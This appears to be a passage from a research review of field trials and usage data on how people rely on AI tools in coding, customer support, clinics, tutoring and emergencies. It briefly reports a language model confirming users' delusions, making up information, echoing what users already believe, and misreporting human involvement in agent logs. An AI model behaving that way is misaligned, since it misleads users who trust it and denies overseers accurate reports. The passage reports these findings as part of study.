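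METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Over more than 800 tasks, the original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% less. The ranges for both estimates include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the original developers' result as essentially unchanged from the first trial. This seems to be a misreading of METR's figure for the change in time, −18%.

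METR regards the new data as very weak evidence of how much AI speeds up developers, because many no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI.

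Withholding a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. AI would save eight hours on three of them and half an hour on each of the other seven, for an overall saving of 27.5%. If she keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of 5%.

Developers were also less likely to finish some tasks if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly gave up on the longest tasks, the ones they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long the original task had taken.

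METR concludes that its estimates of the speedup from AI are probably too low. This assumes that AI helps more on the tasks developers withheld, and developers in the first trial badly misjudged its effect. Developers may still be right about which tasks AI helps with most, even if they overestimate how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, or 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large selection effect.

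METR is considering other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, or give all developers the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. As people come to rely on AI, it becomes harder to measure how they would do without it, because the developers who rely on it most are the least willing to work without it in a study.

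### Customer support

In two large studies of customer support, workers had access to an AI assistant and chose whether to use it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Training schedules and a limited budget largely determined when each agent got access, so the researchers compared changes in performance between agents who had the assistant and colleagues who didn't have it yet.

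Access to AI raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents. The most skilled fifth worked no faster overall, solved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores.

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions. The 20% of agents who followed the fewest in their first month became about 10% more productive, while the 20% who followed the most became nearly 25% more productive. Agents may have followed more suggestions if the suggestions suited their work, so this doesn't prove that following more would have helped everyone.

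The assistant gave no suggestions when it had too little training data on a topic, so agents couldn't rely on it there. In terms of Gans's bridge, this closed some of the longest spans. Access shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. The gain was largest on moderately rare topics because agents already knew how to handle common problems and the assistant could help less with the rarest.

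Agents generally followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time. The most skilled agents did so as quickly as the others, even though the quality of their chats had fallen slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of them were relying on the assistant too much, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply took less effort than writing a better one.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In January and February 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired customer service agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents with access used it in 21.5% of their chats.

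Access to the assistant reduced the time it took to identify a problem by about 3 seconds and the share of dissatisfied customers by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35%. It had no measurable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days (38% overall), so customers were no more likely to have their problem solved. Ni and colleagues note that the assistant gave agents no new powers, such as the authority to approve refunds outside the usual rules.

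The trial can also separate the effect of access from the effect of use. Access raised average daily use by about 23 percentage points among agents with rated chats. Dividing the 1.2-point drop in dissatisfaction by 0.23 gives a drop of about 5 points in chats where access led agents to use the assistant. But agents chose to use it in these chats, so the company might not get the same benefit if it required them to use it in every chat.

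The estimated effects of access varied greatly with the ratings that agents had received in the four weeks before the trial.

| Agents by earlier rating | Change in time to identify the problem | Change in rating (out of 5) | Change in share of dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
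| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

The lowest-rated fifth also used the assistant most, in 39% of chats compared with 18% for the highest-rated fifth. If the estimates are right, the people it helped most were the ones who used it most.

However, luck probably explains part of the pattern. Agents received about 65 ratings each during the four-week trial, and individual ratings varied so much that chance alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.2 points. If ratings were as frequent before the trial, some agents in the top fifth had been lucky, and their averages would have fallen without the assistant. Some in the bottom fifth would have improved anyway. Comparing treated agents with untreated agents from the same fifth would remove this effect. The paper's main equations adjust for each agent and each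 day but not for this drift within each fifth. If the analysis by fifths has the same form, it exaggerates the gains at the bottom and the losses at the top. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same problem in their data and found no strong sign of it.

Ni and colleagues have some evidence of harm to the top agents that doesn't depend on ratings. When these agents used the assistant, they took an estimated 8.6% longer to respond over the whole chat, and the share of customers who returned within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. The delays came late in the chat, after the assistant had finished making suggestions. Agents handled several customers at once, and the top agents seem to have spent more time in their other chats.

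Overreliance on bad suggestions is a less likely explanation, since the top agents used the assistant least. But neither the top fifth of agents nor the bottom fifth was good at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The top fifth used 19.7% of suggestions that matched the problem they eventually recorded and 15.5% of those that didn't. The bottom fifth used 40.4% and 37.0%, respectively.

If switching between chats caused the harm, no benchmark of the assistant's answers would have detected it, not even one weighted by reliance. The answers could all be right while a customer in another window waited longer.

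### Business advice

In customer support, weaker workers gained the most. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, found that stronger performers gained more among small business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 640 owners to receive either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Owners with the adviser decided what to ask and which advice to follow.

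Access to the AI adviser had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. The difference between these effects is more certain than either estimate alone, and the gain for the stronger businesses is the least certain.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they chose to act on. The adviser's benchmark score would therefore have been about the same for both groups, as would a use-weighted score, which counts each question in proportion to how often people ask it. Only a score that accounted for which advice people followed could have differed between the groups. In an article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers attribute the difference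 to the owners' judgement. That is plausible, but the trial assigned access to the adviser, not judgement, and stronger businesses may also have had more money or time to carry out good ideas.

The type of work may explain why weaker customer-support agents gained and weaker business owners lost. The supplier of the software company's assistant had trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats. A new agent could therefore do better just by sending the suggested reply. But a shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get five reasonable ideas and have to work out which one suits her shop.

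### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

The Kenyan company Penda Health built AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and comments on possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda learned that it had to work closely with clinicians to get them to use the tool. OpenAI, Penda's partner in the study, reports that across 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The figures come from later reviews of the visits, which can't show whether patients recovered sooner.

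*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial in 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without a version of AI Consult that ran on GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. AI Consult gave its advice automatically, but clinicians chose whether to follow it.

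Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others. The raw difference is misleading because the two groups of clinicians saw patients in different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers found better notes in the AI group, with much higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

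AI Consult showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these cases and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians seem to have relied on the advice far too little, which could explain why better advice didn't clearly lead to better recovery.

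A study in Nigeria gives a reason to doubt that explanation. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers at two clinics examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. The researchers had a language model comment on every plan, and the health workers then revised the plans as they saw fit. The study had no separate control group because each patient had a plan from before the advice and one from after it.

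A physician who had seen neither plan then examined and treated the same patient. Afterwards, the physician rated both plans without being told which was which. Abaluck and colleagues therefore had ratings from someone who had seen the patient, whereas most studies rely on reviewers who see only the notes.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them give better care. But the physicians, who had found errors in 64% of the original plans, saw no measurable improvement in the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from about 38% to 36%, while the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

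Academic doctors who saw only the written notes also rated both versions of the plans for 59 patients, chosen mainly because the treating physician had seen serious problems or a large change between the plans. In their ratings, the advice reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. In the treating physicians' ratings of the same patients' plans, the drop was 4 points, which could have been due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the medicine.

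The model made 3.8 recommendations for change per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. The health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away. Like Alibaba's agents, they could hardly tell the two apart. If they had followed every recommendation, each plan would have had on average about 1.2 more changes that brought it closer to the physician's and 0.9 more that moved it away.

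Incomplete notes caused some of the model's mistakes, a problem that also affected the laypeople in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the symptoms, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

Laboratory tests confirmed that the advice was poorly targeted. It led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. In the remaining case, the model had advised confirming that the malaria test was positive before treating the patient, which a benchmark would have counted as right, but the health worker removed the test and kept the medicine.

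The Nigerian results show that advice can look good in the notes yet do little to bring health workers' decisions closer to those a doctor would want. They don't prove that clinicians in Kenya were right to ignore AI Consult, because the systems and health workers differed and the physician's plan is an imperfect standard. The 92% rating in Kenya came from experts who had only the records. Without knowing how patients would have done if clinicians had followed more of the advice, it is impossible to tell how much of the clinicians' resistance was underreliance.

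### Results with and without the tool

An AI system can help a pupil with today's exercise and still leave them worse prepared for the exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They decided which students could practise maths with a tutor based on GPT-4, and those students decided how to use it. One version of the tutor, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other, GPT Tutor, had instructions meant to protect learning.

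*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that access to GPT Base improved students' performance by 48% and access to GPT Tutor improved it by 127%. After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had access. The title of the later version limits the warning to AI "without guardrails".

The first measurement shows what students can do with the AI, and the second shows what they have learned for situations in which they can't use it, such as an exam or the next lesson, if it builds on this one. In the average-gain formula, relying on GPT Base had a positive d for the exercise and a negative d for later work. A trial that ended with the practice sessions would have recorded only the gain. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", as further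 evidence that students use AI to avoid the thinking that learning requires, but cautions that the paper doesn't settle how much harm this does.

Workers don't always lose skill this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages of the customer-support assistant, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got access. The advantage grew the longer they'd had the assistant, and it appeared only among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

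Such failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats during the failures may have differed from other chats. But there is a sensible reason why the agents might have learned something when the students with GPT Base didn't. An agent who sends a suggested question sees how the customer responds and can use the question again the next day, while a student who copies the answer to an equation may never see how to solve it.

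### Hidden losses and late effects

Some people did worse with AI even where the average effect was positive or close to zero. In customer support, agents improved on average, but quality fell slightly among the best agents, and perhaps by more at Alibaba. Among Kenyan business owners, the average effect was close to zero, but the weakest did worse and the strongest may have done better. A manager therefore can't assume that AI will mainly help the least skilled, or that an average gain means nobody is worse off.

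The Penda trial found no group of patients that clearly did worse with AI Consult. The estimates favoured it in 14 of the 16 clinics, and its effect didn't measurably differ by patients' age, sex or time of visit. Treatment failed for only 196 patients in total, though, so the trial could easily have missed harm to a small group. Agweyu and colleagues say detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

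The 14-day follow-up was also too short to show some benefits. Treating high blood pressure, the condition the Nigerian study's two groups of doctors disagreed about most, prevents strokes years later. Reliance can also change over time, so a short trial may measure the results of a pattern that doesn't last. At Alibaba, use of the assistant was still rising when the four weeks ended. At the software company, the agents who had at first followed the fewest suggestions were following over 50% more by the fifth month.

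Using AI can create work for people outside the trial. METR timed developers on their own tasks, but colleagues then have to review the code and deal with any faults. *Vibe Coding* summarizes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. Unlike a randomized trial, these data can't show how much of the increase AI caused, because the companies may have changed in other ways at the same time.

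Trials also take so long to run and publish that the systems they test are old by the time the results appear. Of the trials published in 2026, Alibaba's tested an assistant from early 2024, and Penda's tested the May 2025 version of GPT-4o. METR's second trial used the newest tools, from late 2025, but developers' reliance on AI obscured its result more than that of any other trial.

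## Usage records: what people ask for and how closely they check

Companies that run AI systems keep records of how millions of people use them. Companies can analyse these records within a month or two, so the records describe newer systems than most field trials do. They show how often people use a system for each task, and these frequencies are the weights in a use-weighted score. Some also show how closely people check the output, which is part of the information needed for a reliance-weighted score.

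### Who uses AI at work

In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but 8% to 17% in the seven other industries. If a score were weighted by use, an employee who uses AI once every working day would count about 50 times as much as one who uses it five times a year, and the score would mostly reflect the needs of a minority with particular kinds of job.

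The reported benefits are just as uneven. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55% of workers used AI for their work less than once a month, if at all. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users were also more likely to have good jobs already. Simply comparing them with other workers would therefore tend to exaggerate what AI does for them.

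Frequent users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

### What people ask for, and when

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. According to *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users, who sent over 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The news site DESIblitz reports that users were asking a question or seeking advice in about 49% of requests, and that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Advice often has no single right answer, so benchmarks made of exam questions or programming tasks test little of it.

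Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude had produced. The conversations came from its chat product and from Cowork, an agent for longer tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Work conversations most often produced documents, while personal ones most often produced explanations or recommendations.

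Personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for fewer business letters and slides and more emotional support, medical answers and investment advice. People may have more time for these questions at weekends, or they may be unable to reach a doctor. If they can't reach a doctor, their alternatives to the chatbot are worse than during the week, but the records can't show which explanation is right.

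Tax questions made up eight times as large a share of American conversations on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If a model gave wrong answers about deductions only in the first two weeks of April, its average accuracy over the year would hardly change, but the mistakes would reach far more people than two weeks of mistakes at most other times.

Frequent tasks aren't necessarily the most important ones. In a study of 207,049 sessions of research use, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions. Scientists in a survey ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). A score that weights tasks by how often people do them would therefore give data analysis more weight than these scientists would.

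Weights also go out of date. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, made up 24% of use in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026.

### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

To protect users' privacy, companies have AI models classify the conversations instead of letting researchers read them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Who's in Charge?* to look for conversations on Claude.ai in which people might be handing over their judgement to the model. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had harmful intentions. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed written instructions to rate each remaining conversation on several scales, from "none" to "severe".

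Opus also summarised what the user and the AI had done. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, using example phrases but no long quotations. The researchers worked from the ratings and these descriptions.

Each step can introduce errors. In tests against human judgements, the first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe counts as agreement.

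Small errors matter most for rare events. Opus rated about 1 conversation in 1,300 as severe on the scale for false beliefs. If it mistakenly gave that rating to just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000, which a 95% agreement rate can't rule out, about two thirds of its severe ratings would be wrong.

Some of the ratings were plainly wrong. One scale was meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority over them, but Opus also flagged users who demanded that Claude call *them* "Master". This reversed relationship was the second most common kind among the flagged conversations that Sharma and colleagues grouped by role.

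Researchers also use models to assess whether a conversation went well. For the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each transcript, including how successful Claude had been. A wrong answer that the user accepts can easily look like a success. The woman with the home office, for example, would probably have ended her conversation satisfied.

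According to PPC Land, the March edition found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. They may have learned to use it better. But people who got poor results may also have left before six months, which would raise the average success rate among those who stayed even if nobody had learned anything.

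Outside researchers can rarely check such results. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic notes that companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions, while public collections of conversations contain too much casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, though it still collected the data for them.

### How closely people supervise agents

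By default, the programming agent Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users can turn this off, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people used these controls in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

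Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and interrupt when necessary. This is plausible because the most common reason for an interruption was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. But someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise after people turned approval off, even if they paid less attention. The records also include only the mistakes that users noticed.

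The most experienced users are also an unusual group. Everyone in this comparison signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted Claude Code are unlikely to have used it that much, so the difference between new and experienced users can't show how much any individual's habits changed.

Less supervision can be reasonable when a system improves. Among Anthropic employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the doubling is less certain than the drop in interventions.

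People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic looked at agents that its customers had built on its models and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of them, but if agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, people were checking least where they most needed to.

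Other findings make this less alarming. Only 0.8% of actions across all tasks appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and some of the riskiest actions seem to have been tests rather than real work. In Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gave users a chance to correct it. However, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true supervision rates were probably lower than 87% and 67%.

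A product's design can change how closely people supervise the same kind of task. In the June Economic Index, Anthropic found that people who wrote a blog post or article in chat or Cowork typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference shrank but remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with a Sonnet model. People can therefore check a model's work to very different degrees even when its benchmark score is the same.

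Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. They responded by building tools to monitor the agents. People can't check that much output in full, so their results depend on which parts they check.

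### Conversations in which people may cede judgement

People who ask about a marriage or a family quarrel can't test the answer the way programmers can run an agent's code. Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways such conversations might lead people astray, using about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The user might come to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. Anthropic gives approximate rates in its summary of the study.

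| What might be distorted | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude as a matter of course | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in different areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

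Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure for software development was below 1%, which pulled the overall rates down because software came up in about 40% of all conversations.

The rates were also higher when users seemed vulnerable, were emotionally attached to Claude, found it hard to function without it or treated it as an authority. Vulnerability was the most common of these conditions, with severe signs in about 1 conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues didn't vary any of the conditions, so the pattern doesn't prove that they cause people to cede judgement. People in crisis also have more difficult decisions to make, which could explain some of the pattern.

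Users mostly asked whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and they seldom objected to the answer. Claude often agreed with what they already believed, and sometimes wrote complete messages for them to send.

This differs from overreliance as defined here, because letting Claude decide may turn out well. Someone who can't find the words for an apology may send a better one with Claude's help. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to another's judgement isn't harmful in itself. They call most of what they measured "potential" because they often couldn't tell from a conversation what the user valued or went on to do. Conversations also don't show what users would have written alone.

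A few conversations showed signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, users had done something that appeared to conflict with their values, often sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because they include only cases where users revealed what had happened during the conversation or returned to it afterward.

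Users' ratings were a poor guide to which conversations were harmful. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Ratings fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Someone who sends a message that ends a friendship soon learns that something went wrong, but can hold a false belief for years without finding out.

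Among these rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why. People may have begun to confide in Claude more, or different people may have started rating their conversations. Users may also have rated fewer other conversations as models made fewer simple mistakes, which would raise the share.

### Tools with recorded outcomes

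Conversation logs can provide realistic questions for a test, but they seldom show which answers people acted on or how things turned out. If the woman with the tax return had used Claude, the log would contain her ten questions, the ten answers and perhaps a thank-you, but not the form she filled in or the penalty she paid months later. Better evidence exists for some older tools that predict risks, because the organisations using them recorded people's decisions and some of what followed.

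Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was in the top range, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A software fault fed wrong information, often zeros, into the model, so some scores that staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and examined what staff had done in 11,802 cases before and after the tool arrived.

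Staff paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, although the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers decided that the family needed services in over half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

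Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly displayed the highest-risk label, they still investigated 57% of the cases, close to the 66% for all cases with that label. At lower scores, an overestimate made little difference to what they did. They may have reasonably thought an unnecessary visit was a smaller mistake than leaving a child in danger.

Staff could make a better decision without noticing that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's full records, so they may often have relied on that information instead of the score. Most of the errors were small, and the recalculated score is also only a prediction. The county didn't learn what services the families it never visited would have needed, so the study can't show how many children the staff missed.

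Still, these staff were much better at telling good advice from bad than the Nigerian health workers or Alibaba's customer service agents. Extra information can't fully explain the difference, because the health workers had examined their patients and the language model hadn't. The hotline staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after its introduction would do as well.

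Hospitals use similar tools to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One widely used model, made by the software company Epic, updates its score throughout a patient's stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) measured the chance that the model's second version would score a randomly chosen case of sepsis higher than a case without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted.

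Of the patients the model flagged during a hospital stay, 14.5% had sepsis. Counting each alert separately is closer to what doctors and nurses experience, and by that count only about 4% were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse could dismiss most of these alerts without relying on the model too little, provided she recognised the few that were right.

The problem occurs at more than one hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) examined 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The updated Epic model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure, but it still produced many false alerts, and its performance varied greatly between institutions.

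Acting quickly on a correct alert may save lives. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) describes a study of another system, TREWS, in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients. Nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so some of this difference may come from how busy the ward or how obvious the illness was. The comparison includes only patients who had sepsis, so it can't show how well clinicians recognised false alarms.

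## Simulated emergencies: overtrust and the quality of urgent advice

Hospital staff can check a sepsis alert by examining the patient. Someone in a fire, or alone at home with a frightening symptom, has fewer ways to check a machine's advice and may follow it more readily. People would then rely on the advice most when the stakes are highest. This heavier reliance lowers a reliance-weighted score only if the advice is also worse in emergencies.

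Researchers have mostly studied overtrust and the quality of urgent advice separately. In some simulations, people respond to a machine whose mistakes the experimenters have planned. In others, AI systems give advice on written emergency scenarios, and nobody acts on the advice.

### Following a robot out of a smoky building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot during a fire after seeing it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, most of them students, did not know what the study was about. A machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of them to a meeting room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, a hidden researcher first steered the robot into the wrong room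 and drove it around in circles.

The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Because that half was only 13 people, the data are still compatible with as few as 75% of people following the robot after seeing it make mistakes.

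The experiment is better evidence of overtrust than of overreliance. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had used, so following the robot may have been sensible. In fires without a robot, people often stay put when the alarm sounds, and some pass a nearby emergency exit to reach a familiar entrance. A robot that gets them moving could improve their response even if it is sometimes wrong.

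Smaller follow-up tests provide clearer evidence of overreliance. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter. Some headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it. Unlike earlier mistakes, mistakes during the emergency made people question the robot.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of the alarm. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (The Christian Science Monitor) reports that they also offered less worrying explanations. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asked whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat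 suit. The experiment had no human guide for comparison, so it can't show whether people defer to robots in particular or to anyone who seems to be in charge.

### Mazes, crowds and cockpits

People were much less forgiving of a robot on a computer screen. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments, with 106 and 129 participants recruited online. Participants had to escape from a simulated office building twice, and before each attempt they chose whether to use a robot guide. Depending on the group, the robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit.

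After poor guidance, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53%. Reported trust correlated fairly strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745). The quality of the robot's guidance was always the same on both attempts, so people who stopped using it after poor guidance were right to do so.

Besides realism, the maze and the smoky building differed in how the robot had failed earlier. In the maze, it had failed to find an exit, the task it was about to repeat, while in the building it had failed to find a meeting room. The maze also gave people an explicit choice between using the robot and going alone. Even in the maze, people could be slow to notice a failure. In pilot tests, some followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

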